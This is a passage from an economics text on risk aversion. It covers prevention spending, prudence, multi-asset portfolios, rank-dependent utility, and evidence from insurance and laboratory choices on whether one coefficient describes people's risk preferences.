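A risk-neutral agent pays because doing so raises average wealth from 28 to 29.6, but the logarithmic agent refuses. Paying would lower her certainty equivalent from 23.5 to 18.8, mostly because she would probably suffer the loss anyway and have 12 left instead of 20.

Paying for prevention hurts in the worst case, helps in the middle one and hurts in the best, so the decision fails the test. A more risk-averse agent puts more weight on the worst case relative to the middle one, which discourages her from paying, but less weight on the best case, which encourages her to pay. Either effect can be stronger.

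When the loss is unlikely, the second effect can outweigh the first. The logarithmic agent would pay at most 4.2 to cut the probability of loss from 0.90 to 0.78, but up to 11.4 to cut it from 0.22 to 0.10. A risk-neutral agent would pay up to 9.6 for either cut, since each reduces the expected loss by 12 per cent of 80. The next table gives the most that CARA agents would pay for each of three cuts of 12 percentage points.

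| Coefficient | 0.90 to 0.78 | 0.22 to 0.10 | 0.12 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.01 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 13.7 |
| 0.02 | 5.5 | 14.6 | 19.4 |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 14.0 | 40.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 58.8 |

In the first column, the amount falls as risk aversion rises. In the second, it rises and then falls, and the most risk-averse agent would pay less than the risk-neutral one. The general reason, described in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (Keffert and Schweizer, 2024), is that an extremely risk-averse agent judges a gamble almost entirely by its worst outcome. If the loss remains possible, spending on prevention only makes that outcome worse. In the last column, the spending rules the loss out, so it has the same effect as full insurance and the ordinary ranking holds.

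### Probability thresholds

In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1985), Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt proved that greater risk aversion always raises spending on loss reduction but may raise or lower spending on prevention.

Their calculation also shows what the answer depends on. Let p be the probability of loss at Ben's best level of spending, and let b and g be his final wealth with and without the loss. Rescale Ann's utility so that it equals Ben's at b and at g, which doesn't affect her choices. A further reduction in the probability is then worth the same to both of them, and only the cost of paying for it differs. Because Ann's utility is more concave, her marginal utility is higher than Ben's at b and lower at g. A further unit of spending therefore costs her more than it costs him if the loss happens, and less if it doesn't. She spends more than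 Ben exactly when

p × [u_A'(b) − u_B'(b)] < (1 − p) × [u_B'(g) − u_A'(g)]

Both brackets are positive, so this holds when p is below some threshold between 0 and 1. Bruno Jullien, Bernard Salanié and François Salanié established this result in *Should More Risk-Averse Agents Exert More Effort?* (1999).

If Ann and Ben are CARA agents with coefficients of 0.02 and 0.01 and the possible loss is 80, the threshold is 31 per cent. If Ann's coefficient is 0.05 instead, the threshold falls to 18 per cent. The threshold depends on both people's preferences, and p depends on how much Ben chooses to spend. Peter thinks it is far from obvious how to test the result empirically. The comparison also assumes that expected utility has a single peak in the amount spent, which risk aversion alone doesn't guarantee for prevention.

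In 1992 George Sweeney and Randolph Beard called one person more cautious than another if she spends more on prevention whatever the relation between spending and the probability of loss. They proved that no two expected-utility agents can be ranked in this way. The threshold explains why when Ann is more risk-averse than Ben in Pratt's sense, because some relations lead Ben to a probability below it and others to a probability above it. Therefore no index of risk aversion, however complicated, is consistent with spending on prevention over a domain that includes all such relations.

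### What prudence adds

Several later results replace the pair-specific threshold with a condition on the third derivative of utility. An agent is prudent if u''' is positive, which means her marginal utility falls more and more slowly as she gets richer. Kimball introduced the term in 1990 and showed that prudent people save more when their future income is uncertain. A prudent agent would also rather bear a fair risk when she is rich than when she is poor, so some economists call prudence downside risk aversion. Agents with logarithmic or CARA utility are prudent, but agents with quadratic utility are not, because its third derivative is zero.

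Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005), in *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, concluded that prudence and prevention "tend to be opponents rather than allies". They compared other agents with a risk-neutral one, who spends until a further unit reduces the expected loss by exactly one unit. At that level of spending, a further unit gives an agent with utility u a benefit of

(u(g) − u(b)) / L

which is her average marginal utility over the range from b to g. The cost is p u'(b) + (1 − p) u'(g). If p is one half, the cost is the average of her marginal utility at the two ends of the range. Prudence means that the marginal utility curve is convex, so the average of the two ends exceeds the average over the whole range. The cost is then greater than the benefit, and she spends less than the risk-neutral agent. This holds even for a prudent agent who likes risk.

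If p is above one half, risk aversion and prudence both reduce spending. If it is below one half, they pull in opposite directions.

Peter gives an example that isolates prudence. An agent with a wealth of 200 has a 65 per cent chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to reduce this to 35 per cent. Paying changes neither the mean of her final wealth, which is 135, nor its variance. It only replaces a 35 per cent chance of ending up unusually rich, with 200, by a 35 per cent chance of ending up unusually poor, with 70. Every prudent agent refuses, and every agent with quadratic utility is indifferent, however large her Arrow–Pratt coefficient. More generally, Denuit, Eeckhoudt and colleagues, in *Tradeoffs for Downside Risk-Averse Decision-Makers and the Self-Protection Decision*, treat any increase in prevention as an increase in downside risk together with a change that the agent likes, and her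 decision depends on how she weighs the two.

How much prudence is too much? Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, answer this for losses with a probability below one half. Suppose an agent is risk-averse and her absolute prudence, −u'''/u'', doesn't rise with wealth. She spends more than a risk-neutral agent if her absolute prudence at b is at most

(1 − 2p) / (pL)

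where p and b are now the risk-neutral agent's loss probability and his wealth after a loss. For a loss of 80, a CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.01 meets this condition if p is at most 36 per cent. A logarithmic agent who would have 12 left after the loss meets it only if p is at most 6.5 per cent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the exact thresholds for these two agents are about 43 and 20 per cent. Its advantage is that the bound itself doesn't depend on anyone's utility function.

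Peter (2020), in *Who should exert more effort?*, extends the approach to a benchmark agent who isn't risk-neutral. He weights the probability of each outcome by the benchmark agent's marginal utility and compares the weighted probability of loss with one half. The third derivative of T takes the place of u'''. For CARA agents, T''' is zero when Ann's coefficient is twice Ben's, and both choose the same spending if Ben's weighted probability is one half. With a loss of 80 and a coefficient of 0.01 for Ben, a weighted probability of one half corresponds to an actual probability of 31 per cent, the threshold found above.

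In all these models, the agent pays for prevention out of the same wealth that bears the loss. *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model* (Menegatti, 2009) lets her pay a period earlier. This reverses the role of prudence, which now increases prevention because spending no longer leaves her poorer when the risk arrives. Peter notes that the one-period results return if she can also save, since she can prepare for the risk by saving instead.

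Some evidence supports the one-period prediction. In *Prudence and Prevention*, Mayrhofer and Schmitz combined measures of people's risk preferences with data on their use of flu vaccination, which makes illness less likely, and mammograms, which reduce the harm from illness. Among people over 60, who are at high risk from flu, they found that prudence had a significant negative effect on prevention.

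One can also keep the same decision but use a stricter ranking of people's risk aversion. Eeckhoudt, Liu and Meyer, in *Restricted increases in risk aversion and their application*, build on Ross's ordering to define further ways of being more risk-averse that give definite predictions for prevention, portfolios and insurance. Like Ross's ordering, these definitions give more predictions because they rank fewer people.

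### Several risky assets

With a safe asset and one risky asset, the more risk-averse investor always holds less of the risky one. With two risky assets, she may hold more of one of them. Suppose Ben has logarithmic utility and Ann has constant relative risk aversion of 2, so Ann is more risk-averse in Pratt's sense. Each has wealth of 100. They can keep money safely at no interest, or buy a bond and a share with the following gains per unit.

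| | Crash (1%) | Slump (4%) | Boom (95%) | Ben holds | Ann holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on one bond | −3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Gain on one share | −1 | −1 | 1 | 87 | 58.3 |
| Ben's final wealth | 4 | 16 | 190 | | |
| Ann's final wealth | 23.8 | 47.7 | 164.3 | | |

Ann holds a third fewer shares than Ben but twice as many bonds. Ben's large holding of shares would nearly ruin him in a crash, which is when bonds lose money, so he can risk holding only a few bonds. Ann would lose less on her shares, so she can risk holding more bonds.

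This doesn't contradict the single-switch test, which applies to one choice with everything else fixed. Another bond hurts in the worst outcome and helps in the other two, so if Ann had to hold 87 shares, as Ben does, she would buy fewer bonds than he does, about 0.6. Similarly, if she could only buy bonds and shares in Ben's proportions, she would buy less of the bundle. But she can choose different proportions, so neither comparison determines how much of each asset she holds.

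### When investors hold the same mix

The one-asset ranking holds again if both investors want the same mix of risky assets. They then differ only in how much of the mix they buy, as if it were a single asset. Economists call this fund separation, because one fund of risky assets and one safe asset would satisfy everyone.

David Cass and Joseph Stiglitz found in 1970 which utility functions produce this result whatever the assets' returns. The reciprocal of absolute risk aversion, called risk tolerance, must be a straight line in wealth:

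−u'(x) / u''(x) = a + bx

CARA utility has b = 0, logarithmic utility has b = 1, and constant relative risk aversion γ has b = 1/γ. To see why the mix is the same, take b above zero, so that marginal utility is proportional to (a + bx)^(−1/b). Write the holding of each asset i as k_i × (a + bw), where w is current wealth. Final wealth x is w plus the gains on all the assets, so

a + bx = (a + bw) × (1 + b × Σ k_j g_j)

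The factor a + bw is the same in every outcome, so it cancels from the first-order conditions. The best k_i therefore depend on b and the assets' returns, but not on a or w. The same argument gives CARA agents holdings of k_i/ρ.

Among investors with the same b, holdings of every asset are thus proportional to risk tolerance at current wealth, the reciprocal of the Arrow–Pratt coefficient. The coefficient is therefore a consistent index of how much they invest in the common mix, even with large gambles and any number of assets. If Ben's wealth were 50 instead of 100, his coefficient would double and he would hold 1.5 bonds and 43.5 shares. Ann and Ben choose different mixes because her risk tolerance has a slope of one half and his has a slope of 1.

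Oliver Hart (not Sergiu Hart) showed in 1975 that this restriction is hard to drop. He found that the one-asset results about how wealth affects investment extend to many assets with arbitrary returns only for utility functions with the separation property.

The alternative is to restrict returns instead of utility. If the gains on all the risky assets are jointly normal, every portfolio's gain is also normal, so its mean and variance describe it fully. Any risk-averse investor wants the lowest variance for whatever mean she chooses. With a safe asset available, the portfolios that do this are all multiples of one bundle, because doubling every holding doubles both the mean gain and the standard deviation. Pratt's theorem then applies to the bundle, so the more risk-averse investor takes a smaller position in each asset. Merton's two-fund result for continuously traded assets rests on similar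 reasoning.

Without either restriction, a ranking can still hold for final wealth. Dybvig's *Increases in Risk Aversion and Portfolio Choice in a Complete Market* (1988) considers a market with enough assets for investors to choose their wealth in each state of the world separately, as Ann and Ben can with a safe asset, a bond and a share. Each investor chooses more wealth in states where wealth is cheap relative to the state's probability. Between one state and a slightly cheaper one, an investor's wealth rises in proportion to her risk tolerance, so wherever Ann and Ben have equal wealth, Ann's rises more slowly. Their wealth levels can therefore cross only once. Ann ends up richer than Ben in the crash and the slump and poorer in the boom, although she holds twice as many of the bonds that do worst in a crash.

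## Preferences outside expected utility

Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability, so one function has to describe both how much a person values extra money and how she feels about risk. In *More pessimism than greediness*, Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2005) attribute to Maurice Allais the objection that there is no reason for these two attitudes to be linked. A person may value each extra unit of money less than the last and still like to gamble, but expected utility rules this out.

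### Weighting outcomes by rank

John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, published in 1982, adds a second function f, which weights probabilities. Order a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting at least xᵢ. The agent values the gamble at

u(x₁) + f(p₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + f(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent is sure of at least the worst outcome, so its utility counts in full. Each improvement in utility over that outcome is multiplied by f(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. The function f rises from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1. If f(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If f(p) is never above p, the agent is pessimistic, because she underweights every improvement. Economists developed the model partly to account for people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2016, *Diversification Preferences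 in the Theory of Choice*).

Yaari's dual theory of 1987 is the special case in which utility is linear, so all of an agent's caution comes from f. The value she assigns to a gamble is then its certainty equivalent, a sum of money that doesn't depend on her wealth.

In a 50-50 gamble, a dual agent with f(½) = ¼ gives the better outcome a weight of ¼ and the worse outcome a weight of ¾.

| | Gamble 1 (gain 12 or lose 10) | Gamble 2 (gain 200 or lose 20) |
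|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | −4.5 | 35 |
| Risk premium | 5.5 | 55 |
| Whole gamble | refuses | accepts |
| Optimal allocation | 0 | unlimited |
| CARA coefficient with the same premium | 0.111 | 0.011 |

Her Arrow–Pratt coefficient is zero, like that of a risk-neutral agent, who would accept both gambles. An observer who assumed CARA utility and estimated her coefficient from her premiums would get an estimate ten times as high from Gamble 1 as from Gamble 2, because Gamble 2's outcomes are ten times as far apart.

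With linear utility, α units of a gamble are worth α times as much as one unit. The dual agent therefore takes none of a gamble if she would refuse one unit of it, and would scale it up without limit if she values it above zero. As the outcomes change, her certainty equivalent varies smoothly, but her allocation jumps from one extreme to the other.

This limits an index even when all agents are dual agents and all gambles are even. If q is the weight on the better outcome, the premium is (½ − q) times the distance between the outcomes, so 1 − q is a consistent index for premiums. But agents with q of 0.25 and 0.20 both take none of Gamble 1 and as much as possible of Gamble 2. These ties make this index only weakly consistent with allocation, which now separates agents no more finely than a yes-or-no decision does.

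### First-order and second-order risk aversion

For a fair bet that wins or loses ε with equal chances, the dual agent's premium is ε/2. The premium of a CARA agent with coefficient ρ is about ρε²/2 when ε is small. The table compares the dual agent's premiums with the exact premiums of a CARA agent with ρ = 0.01.

| ε | Dual agent | CARA agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
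| 100 | 50 | 43.4 |
| 122 | 61 | 61 |
| 200 | 100 | 132.5 |

The ranking reverses at about ε = 1.22/ρ, although the small-risk formula gives 1/ρ. Whatever his coefficient, the CARA agent is less cautious than the dual agent about small enough bets and more cautious about large enough ones, so no index can rank the two consistently over bets of all sizes. Adding a tiny sum to both outcomes would give these bets a positive average without changing either agent's premium.

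Segal and Spivak (1990), in *First order versus second order risk aversion*, named the two patterns. Risk aversion is first-order if the premium for a small fair risk shrinks in proportion to the size of the risk, and second-order if it shrinks in proportion to its square. Epstein and Zin (1990) describe a first-order premium as proportional to the standard deviation and a second-order premium as proportional to the variance. An expected-utility agent is first-order risk-averse only at wealth levels where her utility has a kink. The dual agent behaves as if her utility had a kink at every sure level of wealth, because the weights depend on which outcome is worse. Segal and Spivak (1996), in *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability*, prove that first-order risk aversion always corresponds to this general kind of non-smoothness.

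Under first-order risk aversion, a person may put no money into an asset with a positive average gain, and may insure fully at a price above the fair one. Neither can happen with smooth utility. Suppose the dual agent has f(p) = p², which fits her weight of one quarter. She faces a 10 per cent chance of losing 50, and cover costs 0.12 per unit, above the fair price of 0.10. The weight on the loss is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, so she insures fully at any price below 0.19, including this one, and buys no cover at prices above it.

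The theorem about short-term investments also fails for her, as it does for an agent whose utility has a kink at her current wealth. An agent with f(p) = p² values a gamble at the expected value of the worse of two independent draws from it. If the gain is normally distributed, this is the mean minus 0.564 standard deviations. Over t years, an asset with a drift of 8 and a volatility of 20 is therefore worth 8t − 11.3√t to her, which is negative for any period shorter than about two years.

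Background risk makes the dual agent more willing to take a bet. Suppose her wealth is equally likely to be at any of n widely spaced levels, and she can add an independent bet of plus or minus ε. Winning or losing the bet now changes her rank only among outcomes near the same wealth level, so the weights on winning and losing are closer together. With f(p) = p², her premium falls from ε/2 to ε/(2n). If there are six levels more than 22 apart, her premium for Gamble 1 falls from 5.5 to 0.92, and she accepts it. Background risk had the opposite effect on the logarithmic agent, who refused Gamble 1 only when her wealth was uncertain.

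### Disliking risk and disliking more risk

An agent is weakly risk-averse if she always prefers getting a gamble's average for sure to taking the gamble. She is strongly risk-averse if she also dislikes every mean-preserving spread, a change that moves a gamble's outcomes further apart without changing its average. Under expected utility, each condition holds exactly when u is concave. In the dual theory, weak risk aversion requires only that f(p) is never above p, while strong risk aversion requires f to be convex.

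Suppose a second dual agent has f(¼) = 0.20 and f(½) = 0.25, with straight lines between these points and the ends of the curve. Her f is never above p, but it isn't convex.

| | Average | Her value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for sure | 50 | 50 |
| 50 per cent chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 50 | 25 |
| 25 per cent chance of 200, otherwise nothing | 50 | 40 |

She prefers the sure sum to either gamble, so she dislikes risk. Yet she prefers the third option to the second, even though the third replaces the second's prize of 100 with an even chance of 200 or nothing. Whether she counts as risk-averse depends on which comparison is used.

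*Risk-insurance parity* (Côté, Wang and Wu, 2025) defines two intermediate conditions, extending the earlier result that links a preference for partial insurance to strong risk aversion. The second dual agent meets one of them, called right-handle risk aversion. She dislikes any mean-preserving spread that worsens only what was already the worst outcome, which is equivalent to preferring insurance with a deductible. Such a person might gamble small amounts and still insure her house.

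Quiggin's monotone risk aversion, another intermediate condition, means disliking any added fair risk that pays more when the agent is already better off. Chateauneuf and colleagues show that an agent is monotone risk-averse exactly when her index of pessimism is at least as high as her index of greediness. The index of pessimism is the smallest factor by which f multiplies the odds against winning, over all probabilities. The index of greediness is the highest ratio of marginal utility at a higher wealth to marginal utility at a lower one, and equals 1 if u is concave. For instance, if f always triples the odds against winning, she is monotone risk-averse even if an extra unit of money is worth up to three times as much to her when she is rich as when she is poor. Strong risk aversion requires both a concave u and a convex f.

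Prudence is harder still to reconcile with weighted probabilities. *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model* (2024) shows that an agent who respects the higher-order rankings of gambles associated with prudence must have an f that is linear for all probabilities below 1, with at most a jump at certainty. Such an agent values a gamble at a weighted average of its expected utility and the utility of its worst outcome. A dual agent who weights the two equally also has f(½) = ¼, and she values Gamble 1, which has an expected value of 1 and a worst outcome of −10, at −4.5.

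### Comparing two agents

Comparing two agents' certainty equivalents can also give a different answer from comparing how much they dislike spreads. Under Yaari's 1969 definition, which is equivalent to Pratt's under expected utility, Ann is more risk-averse than Ben if her certainty equivalent is no higher than his for every gamble. If both are dual agents, this holds exactly when f_A(p) is never above f_B(p), because f multiplies each improvement on the worst outcome. But it doesn't imply that Ann dislikes spreads more than Ben does. If Ann is the second dual agent and Ben is risk-neutral, she meets the definition, yet she would pay to exchange the 50 per cent chance of 100 for the 25 per cent chance of 200, and Ben wouldn't.

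Chew, Karni and Safra (1987), in *Risk aversion in the theory of expected utility with rank dependent probabilities*, give a stricter definition that covers rank-dependent agents in general. Under it, Ann is more risk-averse than Ben exactly when her utility is a concave transformation of his and her f is a convex transformation of his. (They apply the weights to the probability of getting at most a given amount, so they call the second transformation concave too.) Only some of the classical results about the demand for assets hold for these agents.

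The derivatives of the two functions give a pair of coefficients, one for utility and one for probability. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2015), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large under Rank-Dependent Utility*, obtain both from a version of Pratt's approximation. Suppose an agent already faces several possible outcomes, and one near the middle has a small probability 2δ. Replace it by two outcomes, ε higher and ε lower, each with probability δ. The amount that she would give up in the middle outcome to avoid this change is approximately

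½ε² × (−u''/u') + ½εδ × (f''/f')

The first ratio is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient at the middle outcome, and the second is evaluated at roughly the probability of doing better. Eeckhoudt and Laeven prove that Ann's premium is at least as high as Ben's for every change of this kind exactly when both of her coefficients are at least as high as his everywhere. Two agents cannot be ranked if one has more curved utility and the other has more curved weighting, as with the CARA agent and the dual agent.

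When two dual agents give the same weight to an even chance of winning, which of them is more risk averse can still depend on the probability of winning. For example, suppose one agent uses f(p) = p² and the other uses g(p) = p/(3 − 2p), which triples the odds against winning. Both give an even chance a weight of 1/4, but the first agent is more risk averse than the second when the probability of winning is below 1/2 and less risk averse when it is above 1/2.

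| Chance of winning | Weight under p² | Weight with tripled odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.01 | 0.036 |
| 50 per cent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90 per cent | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The first agent is more cautious about long shots and the second is more cautious about likely gains.

A single number can again rank agents consistently if they are similar enough. Among dual agents who multiply the odds against winning by a constant factor, that factor is a consistent index for premiums over all gambles. If agents share the same f and have CARA utility, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient is a consistent index for premiums, because f changes each gamble's probabilities in the same way for every agent and Pratt's theorem applies to the changed gamble. The coefficient is only weakly consistent with allocation, because if f(½) = ¼, all of these agents hold none of Gamble 1, whatever their coefficients.

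### Measuring the coefficient from choices

The Arrow–Pratt coefficient isn't directly observable, since it requires derivatives of a utility function that nobody sees. Baillon and L'Haridon (2021), in *Discrete Arrow–Pratt indexes for risk and uncertainty*, propose a version that uses choices alone. For two wealth levels x and y, with x below y, find the level m that lies halfway between them in utility. Their index for the interval is

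1/(m − x) − 1/(y − m)

The more concave the utility function, the closer m is to x and the higher the index. Under expected utility, m is the certainty equivalent of an even chance of x or y. For the logarithmic agent with a wealth of 100, the index is 0.0100 over the range of Gamble 1 and 0.0065 over that of Gamble 2, which are exactly her Arrow–Pratt coefficients at the two midpoints. With CARA utility, the index is too high by 2 per cent for a coefficient of 1 and an interval of length 1, and the error levels off at about 44 per cent for very long intervals. A common alternative, dividing the risk premium by half the variance, gives an estimate that falls towards zero as the interval grows.

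For the dual agent, the same calculation gives 0.121 over Gamble 1 and 0.012 over Gamble 2, but these values come from her weighting of probabilities rather than from curved utility. Baillon and L'Haridon therefore define a robust index, which finds m from bets whose outcomes never change rank. Suppose that raising the worse outcome of a bet by a fixed amount compensates the agent for having x instead of m as the better outcome, and also for having m instead of y. Her weights on the two outcomes are the same in both comparisons, so they cancel, and the utility of m is halfway between the utilities of x and y.

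The dual agent's m is then halfway between x and y in money, and her robust index is zero on every interval. This correctly describes her utility but leaves out all of her caution. Baillon and L'Haridon describe the robust index as measuring how risk-averse people would be if they maximized expected utility. The robust index also has a separate value for each interval, so two people's indices can cross, just as their coefficient curves can. Comparing the robust and ordinary indices is useful for testing whether a person maximizes expected utility, because for bets with two outcomes the ordinary index has a unique value for each interval only if the person does.

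Montesano (1986), in *A Measure of Risk Aversion in Terms of Preferences*, proposed an index computed from certainty equivalents alone. The index is zero whenever the axioms of expected utility hold, and its derivative is proportional to the Arrow–Pratt coefficient. So it again takes two numbers, the index and its derivative, to describe someone's caution about small risks.

### A matrix instead of a number

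In 2003 Robert Nau gave up on a single number and proposed a matrix. His agent has a certain wealth in each possible state of the world, and a smooth function U of all these wealth levels together, which need not be an expected utility. Let Uⱼ be the marginal utility of money in state j. Dividing it by the sum of the marginal utilities in all states gives πⱼ, the price that she would pay now for a small unit of money in that state. The entries of the matrix are

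rⱼₖ = −Uⱼₖ / Uⱼ

where Uⱼₖ is the change in Uⱼ as wealth in state k rises. For a small bet that pays zⱼ in state j and has an average of zero at her own prices, the premium is approximately half the sum of πⱼrⱼₖzⱼzₖ over all pairs of states.

Under expected utility, money in one state doesn't affect the value of money in another, so only the diagonal entries are nonzero. If wealth is also the same in every state, these entries all equal the Arrow–Pratt coefficient and the formula reduces to Pratt's. For an agent with logarithmic utility whose wealth is 50 or 150 with equal probability, the diagonal entries are 0.02 and 0.0067, and her prices are 0.75 and 0.25. A bet that loses 1 in the poor state and wins 3 in the rich one averages zero at those prices, and its premium is 0.015.

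The matrix can be used without knowing the agent's true probabilities or a riskless starting point. But matrices don't generally rank people by risk aversion. With three or more states, one person's premium can be higher than another's for some small bets and lower for others, even if both have the same prices.

The matrix is also of little use for the dual agent. When her wealth is certain, U has a kink and the matrix doesn't exist. When her wealth differs from state to state, a small bet leaves the ranking of the states unchanged, so U is linear nearby and every entry is zero.

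## Whether one coefficient fits people's choices

An expected-utility agent has one coefficient of risk aversion at each level of wealth, and each choice she makes about risk narrows down what it can be. Researchers who observe the same person in several decisions can therefore check whether one coefficient fits them all. A less demanding test, and the only one a consistent index has to pass, is whether the people who are most cautious in one decision are also the most cautious in the others.

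### Deductibles for cars and homes

Suppose a household can lower its car insurance deductible, the part of a loss that it pays itself, from 500 to 250 dollars for an extra 20 dollars a year. The chance of a claim is 5 per cent, so the lower deductible saves only 12.50 a year on average, and a household with CARA utility buys it only if its coefficient is above about 0.0013. Lowering the home deductible from 1,000 to 500 costs 60 a year, and the chance of a claim is 4 per cent, which puts the cut-off at about 0.0016. If the household keeps the high deductible on its car but buys the low one on its home, no single coefficient fits both choices.

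In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) tested whether a single coefficient could explain each household's actual choices of deductible for home and car insurance. They assumed that households maximize expected utility and know their own claim rates, which could differ between households and types of cover. A single coefficient for each household did not fit the data. Many households appeared more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars, and this result held under several alternative assumptions.

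The inference depends heavily on what households believe. If the household in the example thinks the chance of a home claim is 6 per cent instead of 4, its cut-off for the lower home deductible falls to 0.0010. Any coefficient between 0.0010 and 0.0013 then explains both its choices. A household that overestimates the risk to its home can therefore appear to have two coefficients.

*Different Contexts* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018) later compared rankings instead of levels, using three choices of deductible for property insurance and two choices of limit for liability insurance. The households' ranking by willingness to bear risk was stable across choices with stakes of similar size, but not across choices with very different stakes. Expected utility allows for this, since two households' coefficient curves can cross. The result held up when the study accounted for differences in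 wealth and access to credit, which would be an obvious reason for such crossings.

### Six choices by the same employees

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, studied the benefit choices that 12,752 employees of the aluminium producer Alcoa made for 2004. Each employee chose health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and decided how to divide pension contributions between nearly riskless funds and riskier ones. Within each domain the options differed only in financial risk, so one could order them from safest to riskiest. The company had just introduced new options in several domains, so few employees were simply keeping an old choice.

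| Pair of choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drugs | 0.40 |
| Health and dental | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability | 0.23 |
| Pension and any of the insurance choices | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.19 |

Health risk probably explains little of the agreement across employees' insurance choices. Employees who expect to be ill might buy more of every kind of insurance whatever their attitude to risk, but controlling for predicted and actual claims hardly changed the correlations.

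An average correlation of 0.19 does not by itself show that preferences are unstable, because even perfectly stable preferences can produce a correlation far below 1. Suppose 100 employees choose between a safe and a risky option in each of two domains. In the first domain, the risky option is so unattractive that only the least risk-averse employee takes it. In the second, it is attractive enough that everyone except the most risk-averse employee does. Even if each employee's coefficient is the same in both domains, the correlation between the choices is only 0.01.

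Einav and colleagues therefore looked for more realistic benchmarks. One was the correlation between employees' health insurance choices in 2003 and 2004, before and after the redesign, which was only 0.20. Another was how well demographic characteristics such as age, sex and wage predicted each choice. An employee's other choices predicted each insurance choice at least four times as well as demographics did, but insurance choices predicted pension choices much less well than demographics did.

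They also calculated the range of coefficients consistent with each choice. For only 8 per cent of employees did the ranges overlap in all six domains. The proportion rose to 31 per cent when they allowed the model to multiply the out-of-pocket costs in each domain by a factor common to all employees and to adjust how income translates into wealth. The best-fitting factors were about a half for health, drugs and disability, as if employees underestimated those risks, and about one and a half for dental care.

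The adjusted model fitted 38 per cent of employees on the five insurance choices alone. But 26 per cent of all employees had chosen the safest option in every insurance domain, and a high enough coefficient fits anyone who does that. Only the other 12 per cent made varied choices that one coefficient could explain.

### The same preferences in four laboratory tasks

Employees' beliefs about their health are hard to observe, but experimenters can tell participants the probabilities. In *A theoretical and experimental appraisal of four risk elicitation methods*, Crosetto and Filippin (2015) compared four common tasks using 350 participants in Jena, Germany, each of whom did only one task.

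In the bomb task, participants collect boxes worth 20 cents each, knowing that one of the 100 boxes contains a bomb that would destroy all their earnings. In the investment task, they divide 4 euros between a safe account and an investment that is equally likely to return 2.5 times the stake or nothing. In Charles Holt and Susan Laury's paired-lottery task, they make ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and the chance of the better prize rises from one pair to the next. In Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman's single-choice task, they pick one of five 50-50 lotteries, which range from a sure 4 euros to either 12 euros or nothing.

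The table compares the median participant with an agent whose relative risk aversion over the prizes is one third. The last column gives the relative risk aversion implied by the median choice.

| Task | Agent with relative risk aversion of 1/3 | Median participant | Implied relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | collects 40 boxes | 40 boxes | 0.34 |
| Investment | invests 1.95 euros | 2.50 euros | 0.25 |
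| Paired lotteries | takes the riskier lottery 5 times | between 3 and 4 times | 0.55 |
| Single choice | picks the fourth lottery (10 or 1) | between the second (6 or 3) and the third (8 or 2) | 0.93 |

The four groups had reported almost the same average willingness to take risks, so the single-choice group is unlikely to have been more cautious by chance.

The tasks might still measure the same preferences with different errors. The single-choice task offers only five options, and slightly risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-loving people all choose its riskiest lottery. To estimate the effect of such features, Crosetto and Filippin simulated 100,000 participants with an average relative risk aversion of 0.20 completing every task. When the simulated participants' preferences fluctuated strongly from choice to choice, the average estimate ranged from 0.16 in the bomb task to 0.44 in the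 single-choice task. Real participants' averages ranged from 0.22 to 0.91, so the design of the tasks explains only part of the difference.

One possible reason for the rest is that some tasks include a riskless option. People may find certainty especially attractive, or they may see any prize below the sure amount as a loss. In the single-choice task, 13.7 per cent of the real participants took the sure 4 euros, but none of the simulated participants was risk-averse enough to do so.

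Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students in Innsbruck four tasks. Three were versions of the bomb, paired-lottery and single-choice tasks, and the fourth asked students to choose between a lottery and various sure sums. The rank correlations between tasks were between 0.22 and 0.37. Each choice implied a range of risk-aversion coefficients, and a student's ranges overlapped in an average of 2.8 of the six pairs of tasks, compared with 1.3 if students had chosen at random. The distribution of overlaps was close to what it would have been if each student's four choices had come from four different students.

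The average coefficient again varied with the task, but the tasks ranked in a different order. Relative risk aversion was about 0.84 in the choices between a lottery and sure sums, 0.63 in the bomb task, 0.60 with paired lotteries and 0.39 in the single-choice task. The single-choice task produced the most caution in Jena but the least in Innsbruck, although the lotteries and the estimation method differed slightly. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount is therefore not enough to correct for the task.

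### How much of the disagreement is noise?

If people's choices are partly random, different tasks will give different results even when everyone has a single stable coefficient. Repeating the same task can test for this randomness. When participants in an earlier experiment by Crosetto and Filippin did the bomb task five times, their choices in different rounds had an average correlation of only about 0.35. The correlations between different tasks in Innsbruck were hardly lower.

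*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence. It combines 57 samples, totalling 579,114 respondents, and 358 measures of risk preference. The measures were behavioural tasks such as lottery choices, questions about how willing people were to take risks, and questions about how often they did things like smoking or drinking. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17.

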